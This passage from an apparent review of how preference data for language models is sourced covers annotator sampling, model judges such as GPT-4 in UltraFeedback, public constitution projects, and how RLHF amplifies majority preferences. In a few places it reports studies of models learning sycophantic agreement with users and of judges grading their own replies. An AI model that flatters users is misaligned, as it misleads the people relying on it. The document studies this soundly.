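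The researchers had hoped to balance education as well but could not. In the balanced American subset, about 77% had at least a college degree. The researchers did not use politics as a criterion, and 34% of that subset leaned left while 15% leaned right. All annotators needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor's staff had to check the explanations. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. These obstacles would affect any project that recruits through a similar platform, whatever quotas it sets.

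### Diversity as a model imagines it

When Llama writes the diverse replies, the model rather than the annotators determines which values count as diverse and how people who hold them would talk. Its traditional reply about talking to one's mother, with its demand for obedience, may strike many traditional people as a parody. An annotator who rejects it may dislike the caricature rather than the value, and the comparison doesn't show which. This problem may partly explain why the default replies were popular in the survey, since Llama wrote the alternatives under instructions to express particular values.

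When building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues told the model not to begin replies with phrases such as "As a…" or "From the perspective of…", which removes the most obvious signs. A stronger check would be to have people who hold a value write some of the replies. In an earlier, small exploratory study, about 200 people in each country wrote the answers they would have liked. Those answers helped the researchers choose the two dimensions, but Llama wrote the candidate replies.

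Replies that vary in values can still be alike in other ways. In the comparison with Chatbot Arena, the two replies in most Community Alignment pairs agreed with the user to the same degree. A developer who wanted to train a model to contradict users when they are wrong would need replies that differ in how much they agree with the user.

Meta's choices also limit the dataset. Its own model wrote the replies. It also drafted the prepared prompts, under instructions that excluded politics, physical health, human rights, and mental or emotional health. The grieving user's message would probably have been excluded too. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but only the prepared prompts were designed to show how many people disagree. An outside advisory group reviewed the plans, but the annotators, like PRISM's participants, supply evidence and have no authority in Coyne's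 sense.

### Later uses and tests

Researchers have used Community Alignment mainly to study differences between countries, groups and individuals. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, used it as a baseline for their own dataset of about 500,000 artificial comparisons, which language models generated from the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B per country with DPO and measured how far its answers lay from that country's average scores on nine cultural dimensions. Training on Community Alignment brought moderate gains for India and none for Brazil, while training on PLURAL helped in all five countries tested. In 62% of blind comparisons, Indian evaluators judged the PLURAL model's reply more typical of their country's values than the Community Alignment model's reply. In Brazil the figure was 52%, which is not distinguishable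 from chance.

This test suits PLURAL better because it scores closeness to a national average, whereas Community Alignment was designed to capture disagreement within countries. The averages also come from a study of middle managers. But Agarwal and colleagues' objection about coverage is fair, because at most two of Community Alignment's five countries, India and Brazil, are outside the West.

Examples of a value can still be scarce in the available data. For *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues searched six public preference datasets, including Community Alignment, for pairs in which one reply clearly expressed a given value more than the other. They wanted 4,000 separate pairs for each of 66 values in Anthropic's written constitution for its models, but had to drop 17 values because the datasets contained too few examples.

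An average can hide a poor fit for some groups even when the replies vary. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on the English part of Community Alignment and measured how much more probable the model made the preferred reply than the rejected one. This margin tended to be smaller for annotators from education groups with few members, a difference that the overall average hid. The test used only 425 examples, so the estimates for the smallest groups are rough.

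In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, which shares an author with Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues gave each annotator separate weights for subjective features of a reply. These weights predicted annotators' choices better than a single set for everyone. People must choose fairly consistently across comparisons for separate weights to help, so this improvement is better evidence of lasting differences in taste than survey scores based on about three choices each.

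## Labels from models and from written principles

For Community Alignment, a model wrote the candidate replies and people chose among them. Many builders of preference data now also use a model to choose, so they do not have to recruit, pay or survey annotators. The labels are still not impartial, because the judging model learned its preferences from earlier data and applies criteria that somebody wrote.

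### UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, set out to give open-source developers a large preference dataset without paying annotators. They built it in three steps:

1. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from the ChatGPT conversations on ShareGPT, and about 10,000 each from the model-rewritten Evol-Instruct and from UltraChat. The rest came from two sets of questions that test truthfulness and from FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks.
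2. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which included GPT-4, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and several Llama models. They also gave each model a short principle to follow, so that the replies would vary more.
3. GPT-4 scored the four replies together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a reason for each score.

This produced about 340,000 pairs. To train a reward model on them, Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores, which gives each criterion equal weight. Harmlessness is not one of the criteria, and they deliberately added no safety conversations.

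The prompts come from older datasets and keep their sampling biases, including ShareGPT's heavy tilt towards English. GPT-4 made all the judgements, so they effectively have one contributor. It also wrote some of the candidate replies, so it sometimes graded its own work.

Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people by having three students judge 400 pairs of replies, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. With ties allowed, chance agreement would be 33%. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time on average, while any two students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority on 68.6% of pairs. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 reflects collective human preferences, although they compared it with only three students.

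GPT-4's judgments and the students' differed more on two of the three test sets than the overall averages suggest. On prompts from UltraChat, GPT-4 judged the researchers' own model the winner 61.0% of the time, while the students did so 46.3% of the time. On prompts from Evol-Instruct, GPT-4 chose that model less often than the students did, at 57.1% against 68.1%. The averages across all three test sets were 67.3% for GPT-4 and 64.3% for the students.

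### Judges in newer open mixtures

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data for its models, so anyone can check who or what judged it. For Tülu 3, released in 2024, the developers collected replies to 271,000 prompts from a pool of 22 models. GPT-4o scored the replies, and the developers paired the highest-scoring reply to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) puts the cost of these labels at about $10,000, or less than four cents a prompt.

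*Tulu 3* (2024) compares several AI judges on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Models trained on labels from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and the largest Llama model had similar benchmark scores, and the developers chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap and fast. Benchmark scores mostly measure ability, so they don't show whether the judges prefer the same advice or tone.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the composition of the preference data for Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in 2025. A GPT model judged 125,000 pairs, and another 10,000 are multi-turn conversations that models generated. A rule called delta learning labels the remaining 125,000 without any judgment of the replies. It counts the reply from Qwen3-32B as preferred and the reply from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size, as rejected.

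The rule works because a clear difference between the two replies matters more for training than an excellent preferred reply. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that using better models to write the replies brought no improvement until the developers also increased the contrast within each pair. The larger model's answer to a mathematical problem is probably better, but for the career prompt, the rule also means that the larger Qwen model's tone, advice and idea of a career are always treated as preferred.

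Such data can teach preferences that nobody chose. In about a fifth of the pairs of each main kind, the preferred reply is over 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter version agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO as before it, and training on the delta-learning pairs alone led to a higher rate than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) asked the same model to choose a sauce. It chose pesto 5% of the time before any post-training, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. The study also tested brands. The brand that the model picks is named only three times in the preferred replies of the 260,000 pairs, so the preference probably comes from indirect associations, which are hard to find by searching the data.

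### A bias in every label

When a single judge labels a dataset, its quirks affect every label, whereas those of many annotators partly cancel out. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested what happens when annotators share a bias. They signed replies from UltraFeedback with first names that signal gender and race, and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour some names. A model that used the names equally often before DPO gave names of the favoured kind a probability of 0.96 afterwards.

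The training had amplified the bias. If annotators add c to the reward of one kind of reply, they choose it over an otherwise equal reply with probability σ(c). A model that fully absorbs the bias through DPO has its odds of writing that kind of reply multiplied by

e^(c/β),

where β is the constant in the DPO loss. With c = 1, annotators choose the favoured kind about 73% of the time. With β = 0.5, a model that starts at even odds ends up writing it 88% of the time, and a smaller β would push the figure higher.

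Ferrara and colleagues also prove that comparing annotators' labels shows how their biases differ, but not how large their shared bias is. A feature that everyone wrongly favours looks the same as one that makes replies better. With only one judge, there are no differences to compare. Somebody has to decide how often the feature ought to appear, which Ferrara and colleagues call a normative decision.

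Model judges also usually pick a single winner, even where people disagree. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two human-labelled preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples and error alone explained less than a quarter of the disagreements.

### Which groups a model judge resembles

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with 971 people who had rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets or the offensiveness of Reddit comments. It used the same agreement score as Santurkar and colleagues. When not told whom to represent, the models agreed most with white, college-educated annotators, and equally with men and women. The agreement score was on average 0.089 higher for white annotators than for Black annotators with base models, and 0.047 higher with instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.047 is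 equivalent to moving 19% of the ratings by one point on a five-point scale.

Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's distribution of ratings often came from one or two people. Matching the groups for the number of annotators shrank the gaps, but the order held for the tuned models and most of the base models.

Telling a model which group to represent improved base models' match with every group. For tuned models, which developers use as judges, it worsened the match with Black annotators by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Asking a model to answer as a woman raised its ratings by 0.039, although women's ratings were almost identical to the average, so the models had learned a stereotype of who takes offence.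 Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that such prompts cannot replace recruiting people from the groups concerned. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, likewise found that reward models fit several demographic groups poorly and that prompting alone did not fix this.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) is more reassuring, concluding that models can label social science data without substantial harm to representation. Across four datasets and three models, the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with an annotator was how much people disagreed about the item, and demographics mattered less. The two results are compatible because groups can differ sharply on a few contested items and hardly at all on the rest, as DICES showed. A judge that does worst on contested items may therefore fail some groups there without much effect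 on the average.

Differences between cultures can be much larger. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compares how representatives of five African communities and five recent model judges, including GPT-5.5, scored AI-generated stories. The judges' scores correlated with those of the Luo representatives at 0.82 to 0.89, but no judge's correlation with the AmaXhosa representatives was statistically significant after correction. The judges gave stories for the Xichangana community average scores between 60 and 69, while its representatives gave them an average of 24.5. Testing a judge only against Luo ratings would not have revealed these disagreements.

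### From annotators to authors

A developer can also write down what the judge should look for. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model first criticises and rewrites its own replies according to a list of principles called a constitution. A model then compares pairs of replies, using one randomly drawn principle each time, and its choices are used to train a reward model. For the career prompt, the principle might be to choose the reply that assumes less about the user's beliefs.

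When a model labels data using written principles, the question of whose values are sampled applies to the people who wrote the principles rather than to annotators. The number of principles on each subject also matters. If ten concern prejudice and one concerns disability, and principles are drawn at random, those about prejudice will be used for ten times as many labels. Merging two similar principles into one halves their combined influence.

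*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution much more easily than the unexplained choices of crowdworkers. But a constitution's text does not fully determine the labels, since two models may apply the same principle differently. *C3AI* (2025) reported that researchers had yet to investigate how far a model trained with a constitution follows any particular principle in it.

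Anthropic drew part of its first constitution from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, partly because people from different legal and cultural backgrounds had drafted it. The company still chose which passages to use and what to add. Two later projects asked the public which principles to include.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which experiments with public input into AI development, asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). They sought a sample roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation, to vote on existing rules or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each on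 average, so the average participant voted on only a small share of the statements.

The public supplied the statements, and researchers at the two organisations selected among them according to the votes. The researchers then grouped by hand the statements they thought meant the same thing and reworded them as principles.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is a kind of majority rule. Polis can apply a stricter test, called group-aware consensus, which sorts people who vote alike into opinion groups and multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement. Suppose there are two groups, and one makes up three-quarters of the participants. If 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one accept a statement, it has 72.5% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 60% of each group accepts has less support overall but scores 0.36.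 The test protects a minority only if its votes are distinctive enough to form a group. It also favours uncontroversial statements, so a constitution built this way gives little guidance on the questions that divide people most.

About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public text put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

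Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The public model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, and it tended to reframe questions on contentious topics positively, while the other model tended to refuse them. Since the constitutions also differed in wording and length, the experiment doesn't show that the public's values alone caused these differences.

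Anthropic did not replace its constitution with the public one. For Claude 3, it later added a principle on respect for disability rights. Chalkidis thinks this principle most likely came from this project.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, which defines how the company wants its models to behave (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people compare specific replies, without requiring them to read or comment on the Model Spec. This difference from Anthropic's project matters because, in PRISM, the qualities people said they valued correlated only weakly with their reasons for choosing a reply.

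The participants came originally from more than 50 countries and lived in 19, with about a third living in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. OpenAI supplied four replies to each prompt, three written to cover a range of realistic opinions and one from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the replies, gave their reasons, scored prepared criteria and wrote their own.

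OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the document. When GPT-5 Thinking was the ranker, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

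The 80% agreement is weaker evidence of support for the Model Spec than it seems. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranker had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. It might have agreed with participants almost as often without the Model Spec. Running the same model without the document would have shown how much of the agreement depended on it.

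OpenAI then used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The second method was slower but caught subtler points. In one conversation, the researcher found that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed.

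After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred some and rejected others. Some changes only clarified the text, while others altered its principles. OpenAI was cautious about effects that participants could not see in a single conversation. For example, a permissive rule might allow political manipulation on a mass scale, and people who judged erotica had not been asked to weigh children's safety or emotional dependence. These are good reasons to avoid copying the rankings directly into policy and to ask participants about the trade-offs. OpenAI did not ask them about the trade-offs or show them the final wording.

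The announcement reports changes to the document but does not compare models trained before and after them, so the effect on the models' behaviour is unknown. Participants in both projects supplied evidence but had no authority in Coyne's sense, because each company decided what to adopt.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI published aggregate figures on its participants' backgrounds and released their responses. Developers have become much less open about the people who label their ordinary training data. Chalkidis used the public documents on six model families, from InstructGPT in March 2022 to GPT-5 in August 2025, to answer ten questions, and graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete). The table summarises his findings on three of them.

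| Model family | Annotators | Prompts | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | vendors, screening and backgrounds in 2022; nothing from GPT-4 on | customers and annotators in 2022; nothing from GPT-4 on | duplicates and personal information in 2022; nothing from GPT-4 on |
| Claude | vendors, selection and backgrounds in 2022; later, only a general description of the work | written by annotators in 2022; nothing later | weakest preferences excluded in 2022 |
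| Gemini | a general statement about diversity in some projects | a general aim of covering safety policies and uses | nothing |
| Llama | entry tests for people who wrote demonstrations in 2023; nothing later | written by annotators in 2023; a vague statement in 2025 | pairs with similar replies excluded in 2024 |
| Gemma | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Qwen | nothing | automatic selection for variety and difficulty in 2024 | nothing |

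Xu and colleagues, citing this survey, say that major developers virtually stopped reporting on annotators after 2022. Llama's reporting declined slightly later. Its 2023 report described its entry tests for annotators in detail but did not give the number of annotators or their backgrounds.

Open developers have since disclosed more about their preference data. The Olmo 3 release includes every preferred and rejected reply, and the 2026 reports on AMALIA and Index SLM identify the models behind much of their preference data. These documents describe in detail the models that wrote and judged replies, but few human annotators were involved. The lack of similar information about commercial models still limits research. *Jury Duty* (2026) found that model judges from American and Chinese developers assessed images differently. The researchers could not explain the difference because they had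 no access to the training data or annotator pools of any system they tested.

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for withholding such information. Chalkidis suggests three further explanations: developers now write mainly about reasoning and other new abilities, they may have nothing new to report about human feedback, and models increasingly supply the feedback. Meta acknowledges in its report on Llama 3 that models generated most of its training data.

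Competition and security are weak reasons to withhold the number of annotators, their countries, ages and languages, or the instructions they received. A rival would gain little from learning that a fifth of a company's annotators live in Kenya. Competition is a plausible reason to keep prompts and filtering methods private, though, and publishing red-team prompts could help attackers. Chalkidis also objects that leaving out details about annotators hides the workers. Journalists have reported since 2023 that companies outsource much of this labour to poorer countries, but the documents he surveyed do not mention it.

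Publishing the data itself allows closer checks. Ai2 describes how researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire used Olmo 3's preference pairs and intermediate models to study what the data had taught the model. The researchers compare a preference dataset to a program that nobody can understand just by reading it. Outsiders also needed the intermediate models to trace each of the pesto and sycophancy changes to a stage of training.

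## What the cases share and what a principled sample would require

The table compares the nine cases. "21 open datasets" are those in which Nayeem and Rafiei counted American and British forms.

| Case | Intended population | Frame for annotators | Prompt source | Annotators | Candidate replies | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | none; the researchers' own standard | freelancers from two vendors | customers and annotators | about 40 contractors | 4 to 9 from OpenAI's models | mostly one judgement per comparison, pooled |
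| HH-RLHF | not defined | US workers on MTurk and Upwork | the annotators | about 30 select workers and a larger pool | 2 from Anthropic's models | one judgement per comparison, pooled |
| Chatbot Arena | not defined | visitors to one website | the visitors | the same visitors | 2 from anonymous models | one score per AI model |
| 21 open datasets | not defined | varies | people and models | people and models | people and models | varies |
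| Aya red-teaming | speakers of eight languages | none for judging | native speakers, with variations by a model | GPT-4 | 2 from Cohere's models | GPT-4's choice |
| DICES | balanced groups in the US and India | recruits in those countries | people provoking a Google chatbot | 160 and 104 people in two subsets | 1 from that chatbot | none; every rating kept |
| PRISM | US and UK publics, and a range of other countries | English-speaking Prolific members | the participants | 1,396 people | up to 4 from 21 models | none; ratings linked to a survey |
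| Community Alignment | AI users in five countries | one labelling platform | annotators and a prepared list | 3,603 people | 4 from one model | none; choices kept by person |
| UltraFeedback | not defined | none | six public datasets | GPT-4 | 4 from a pool of 17 models | average of four scores |

Only DICES, PRISM and Community Alignment set demographic targets for their annotators. Those three also left whoever trains on the data to decide how to combine the judgements, and the usual method ignores who made each one. Models wrote the replies in every case except some of the open datasets. The cases differ most in whether annotators judged replies to their own prompts and in how many people judged each reply, which ranged from one to more than a hundred.

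### Role, population and frame

Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to conducting a survey. They recommend defining a target population, recruiting with quotas through several channels, and recording annotators' backgrounds so that weights can correct the sample later. Dataset builders first have to decide what the annotators are there to do, because the right population depends on it.

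Coyne advises developers to split annotation into separate questions and give each its own procedure. If someone asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, people with medical knowledge would check the dose, annotators would judge the tone by the company's standards, and a sample of the public would help decide whether the chatbot should answer. Coyne does not say how to weigh the answers when they conflict.

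The role also determines whether proportions matter. Coyne distinguishes a diverse group, which contains a wide range of people, from a representative one, whose makeup matches the population's. Finding out which harms a reply could cause requires a diverse group, since one person may notice what a thousand others miss, while a representative group is needed to estimate how many people would object.

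The population to sample can be the users, the people affected, or a public. For a chatbot that helps landlords write to tenants, the users are landlords and the people affected include tenants, who may never use it. The public might be all adults in the country. Landlords can judge whether the chatbot saves them time, but they are a poor sample for judging whether its letters are intimidating.

A company has a good sampling frame for its own users, because it can draw accounts at random and invite their owners. To sample a public, it could use a population register or a list of addresses, and offer phone or in-person interviews to people who are seldom online. A tenants' advice service could help it reach people affected by the landlords' letters. No channel reaches everyone, so the builder should record which channel reached each person and check whether answers differ between channels.

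### A grid for the prompts

Prompts need to be stratified separately from people, because a sample of people can match the census and still ask mostly about one topic, such as recipes. Biber's situational parameters are one way to divide the requests. The grid below applies three of them (channel, setting and purpose) to requests for a general assistant. Each cell has an invented request and a rough estimate of how many similar requests public chat logs contain.

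| Purpose | Private, typed | Workplace, typed | Dealing with an institution, typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get facts or instructions | how long to boil an egg (many) | why a line of code fails (many) | how to contest a parking fine (few) | the next step of a recipe, from someone kneading dough (none) |
| Decide what to do | whether to move back home (some) | whether to report a colleague (few) | whether to accept a settlement (few) | whether a parent's fall needs a doctor (none) |
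| Write for other readers | a short story (many) | a summary of a confidential file (few) | a letter to an immigration office (few) | a letter dictated by someone who cannot write (none) |
| Express feelings | grief after a death (few) | anger at a manager (few) | fear before a court hearing (few) | loneliness late at night (none) |

The spoken column is empty because WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain only typed conversations. The estimates of "few" are inferred from how the logs were made, since people with a confidential file or a court case have good reason to avoid a site that publishes conversations. A company could replace these estimates with counts from its own logs.

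Logs can supply prompts for the cells they cover well. For the others, a builder can ask people who have been in the situation to write what they would have typed, much as the PLACES researchers did with students. For spoken requests, the builder needs recordings. The builder should also note how common each kind of request is in real use, so that later users can weight the prompts by frequency if they need to.

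The grid must stay coarse at first. Splitting each of its 16 cells into ten languages makes 160 cells, which requires 8,000 prompts at 50 per cell. Splitting those cells by three levels of the writer's education would triple the total.

People from every demographic stratum should judge replies to the same prompts. In PRISM, participants rated replies to their own prompts, which made it hard to separate the effect of their preferences from the effect of the topics they chose. The replies to each prompt must also differ from one another, for example through negatively correlated sampling.

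### Dividing 3,000 annotators among five groups

Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 annotators, and the population consists of five groups with shares of 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3%. Under proportional allocation, the developer recruits from each group according to its share, and under equal allocation, it recruits 600 from each. A compromise is to make the number recruited from each group proportional to the square root of its share.

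| | Proportional | Square root | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with 50% | 1,500 | 1,044 | 600 |
| Group with 25% | 750 | 738 | 600 |
| Group with 15% | 450 | 572 | 600 |
| Group with 7% | 210 | 390 | 600 |
| Group with 3% | 90 | 256 | 600 |
| Margin of error, smallest group | ±10.3 points | ±6.1 points | ±4.0 points |
| Effective total after weighting | 3,000 | about 2,630 | about 1,760 |
| Margin of error, whole public | ±1.8 points | ±1.9 points | ±2.3 points |

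The margins are 95% intervals for an evenly split question. For n people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/n).

With equal allocation, the smallest group makes up a fifth of the annotators but only 3% of the public. A national estimate must therefore weight each answer by its group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. An answer from the largest group counts 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 times, and one from the smallest counts 0.03/0.20 = 0.15 times. If group h has population share W_h and n_h annotators, the effective total is

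n_eff = 1 / Σ (W_h² / n_h).

This is the effective number of contributors, with each person's weight as their share. For equal allocation it is 600/0.3408, or about 1,760. By paying 3,000 people, the developer gets a national estimate about as precise as one from 1,760 people in the right proportions.

Equal allocation is usually worth the loss of national precision. It widens the national margin of error by half a percentage point and narrows the smallest group's by more than six. The compromise of allocating by the square root of group size leaves the national margin almost unchanged. To train a reward model on the sample, the developer multiplies each comparison's loss by the annotator's weight. The extra annotators from the smallest group then improve the estimate of its views without raising its influence above 3%. Giving a minority more influence is a separate decision, which the developer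 should defend openly.

A sample can also be allocated equally across countries but proportionally within them. For PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, whatever the country's size. Within each country they sampled proportionally by sex, four age bands and three levels of education, which makes 24 combinations with about four people in each. Simulations showed that 100 people could closely match a country's demographic makeup. Even so, a national percentage based on 100 people has a margin of error of almost 10 points, and four people are too few for a developer to learn what a country's older women with little schooling think.

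### Correcting the sample afterwards

Recruitment seldom goes to plan, so survey researchers also adjust the weights once they know who took part. This is post-stratification. If p_h is the share of group h in the sample that prefers a reply, the estimate for the population is

p = Σ W_h p_h.

Quotas and post-stratification work well together. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey in Switzerland, set quotas for age, gender and language region. A survey company then weighted the answers by those three traits and by education and political orientation. A dataset builder could likewise weight by traits that are hard to recruit for directly.

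Weighting cannot supply the views of a group that is missing from the sample. Suppose a missing group makes up 20% of the population, and 60% of everyone else prefers the brisk reply to the career prompt. The share of the whole population that prefers it could be anywhere from 48% (0.8 × 60%), if nobody in the missing group agrees, to 68%, if all of them do, so the sample cannot establish which reply most people prefer.

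Very small groups cause a similar problem. If the 3% group should have 90 people in a proportional sample and only five take part, each of them counts 18 times, so one misunderstanding can shift the result. Researchers often deal with this by merging small strata. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), which samples from the LISS survey panel, merges any stratum with fewer than five eligible people into the nearest compatible one. But researchers have to judge which strata are compatible. Younger Asian women or white women of the same age could represent the Asian women aged 45 to 54 missing from PRISM's sample, and the two choices might give different answers.

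Post-stratification also assumes that participants resemble non-participants in the same group. Giving more weight to the few retired people in an online panel does not reveal what retired people without internet access think.

### Pilot, revision and documentation

A pilot with 30 people from each of the five groups would have a margin of error of about 18 points per group. That margin is too wide to compare opinions, but the pilot is large enough to find faults in the procedure. The builder can see which prompts people misunderstand, whether the same person rates a repeated item consistently, and whether annotators find the candidate replies too similar to choose between. The results may also justify splitting a cell in which people disagree sharply, or merging two cells that get the same judgements. A second round then tests the revised design, following Biber's cycle.

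Dataset builders can record these decisions using two documentation standards from the last decade. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, explain why the builders chose the texts, which language varieties the texts contain, who the speakers and annotators were, and the situation in which people produced the texts. Datasheets for datasets, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, also cover the dataset's purpose, collection, processing, intended uses and maintenance. Zaghouani recommends both for dialect resources but finds adoption uneven.

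Documentation for preference data also needs to include the instructions to annotators, the models and prompts behind the candidate replies, the population targets and the weights. Zaghouani advises storing synthetic text separately and labelling it with the date and the model and prompt that produced it. Xu and colleagues ask builders to release each annotator's judgements. They point to HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset that at first contained only the average rating for each item and later added the individual ratings. An average of 3 out of 5 could mean that everyone was indifferent or that half the annotators loved the reply and half hated it.

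### How 60% becomes 98%

A model can be one-sided even if the sample is fair. Suppose a perfectly representative sample compares two replies to the career prompt, and 60% prefer the brisk one to the gentle one. A reward model that fits these comparisons exactly gives the brisk reply a higher score by

ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty that keeps the model near its fine-tuned version is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The policy that maximises the average reward minus this penalty is

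π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

If the fine-tuned model was equally likely to give either reply, the odds of the brisk reply after training are

e^(0.405/β) = 1.5^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The model gives the brisk reply 98% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this result for both reinforcement learning and DPO. Only β = 1 would reproduce the 60/40 split, but they report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the odds would be an 18-digit number.

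Better sampling would not prevent this. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the bias remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The starting model also matters. If it favoured the gentle reply nine to one, the final odds for the brisk reply would be 58/9, or about 6 to 1. Developers often stop training before the optimum, which weakens the effect, but Xiao and colleagues point out that training still moves the model towards a biased target.

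Amplifying the majority is useful when the minority is wrong. If 60% of annotators recognise the correct answer to a sum, the model should not give the wrong answer 40% of the time. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about noisy labels, where overweighting the majority works like a majority vote. But the formula treats a difference in taste the same way as a mistake.

Matching the population's proportions is not always best for tastes either. Suppose 60% of users prefer a brisk reply, 40% prefer a different one, and each is satisfied only by the reply they prefer. A model that always gives the brisk reply satisfies 60% of users. A model that randomly gives the brisk reply 60% of the time and the other reply 40% of the time satisfies 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Proportional replies are easier to defend when a user asks for several ideas, or when millions of people might otherwise hear the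 same opinion on a contested subject.

### Preserving disagreement in training

Some remedies keep the disagreement in the reward model. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) train reward models to estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number, so a reply that divides annotators gets a wide range. On HH-RLHF, the method detected the conflict between the helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. When they penalised replies with uncertain scores, the reward model was much less likely to favour replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The method shows where people disagree, but the developer still has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

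*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set of reward functions instead. If 60% of people prefer a reply, about 60% of the functions should score it higher. The method needs no demographic labels, and developers can use each function to train a model with a consistent point of view.

Others change the penalty. Slocum and colleagues split it into a part that keeps the model close to its starting point and a part that rewards variety. One setting of the second part reproduces the population's proportions in theory. But the quality of the text fell as variety increased, so they got the best results somewhere between that setting and the standard method. Xiao and colleagues developed a related penalty that, in tests on two small models, reduced the gap between each model's distribution of replies and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

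A developer can also give groups different weights. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, infer groups from the comparisons, train a reward model for each, and then train the language model for the group it serves worst. They illustrate the problem with film reviews. Most of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones, and standard training produced positive reviews of any length. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) makes the compromise adjustable:

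loss = (1 − χ) × average loss over groups + χ × loss of the worst-served group.

At χ = 0 only the average matters, and at χ = 1 only the worst-served group does. High values of χ are risky when groups are small, because inconsistent labels alone can give a group the highest loss.

Personalisation avoids the conflict by giving different people different replies. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed an algorithm that learns from one comparison per user and serves several overlapping groups at once. Handling every combination of ten groups separately could require 1,024 learning problems. They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best single mix of coffees would have been 1.08 times as satisfying as what the algorithm chose. The figure was 1.28 for a method that treated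 everyone alike.

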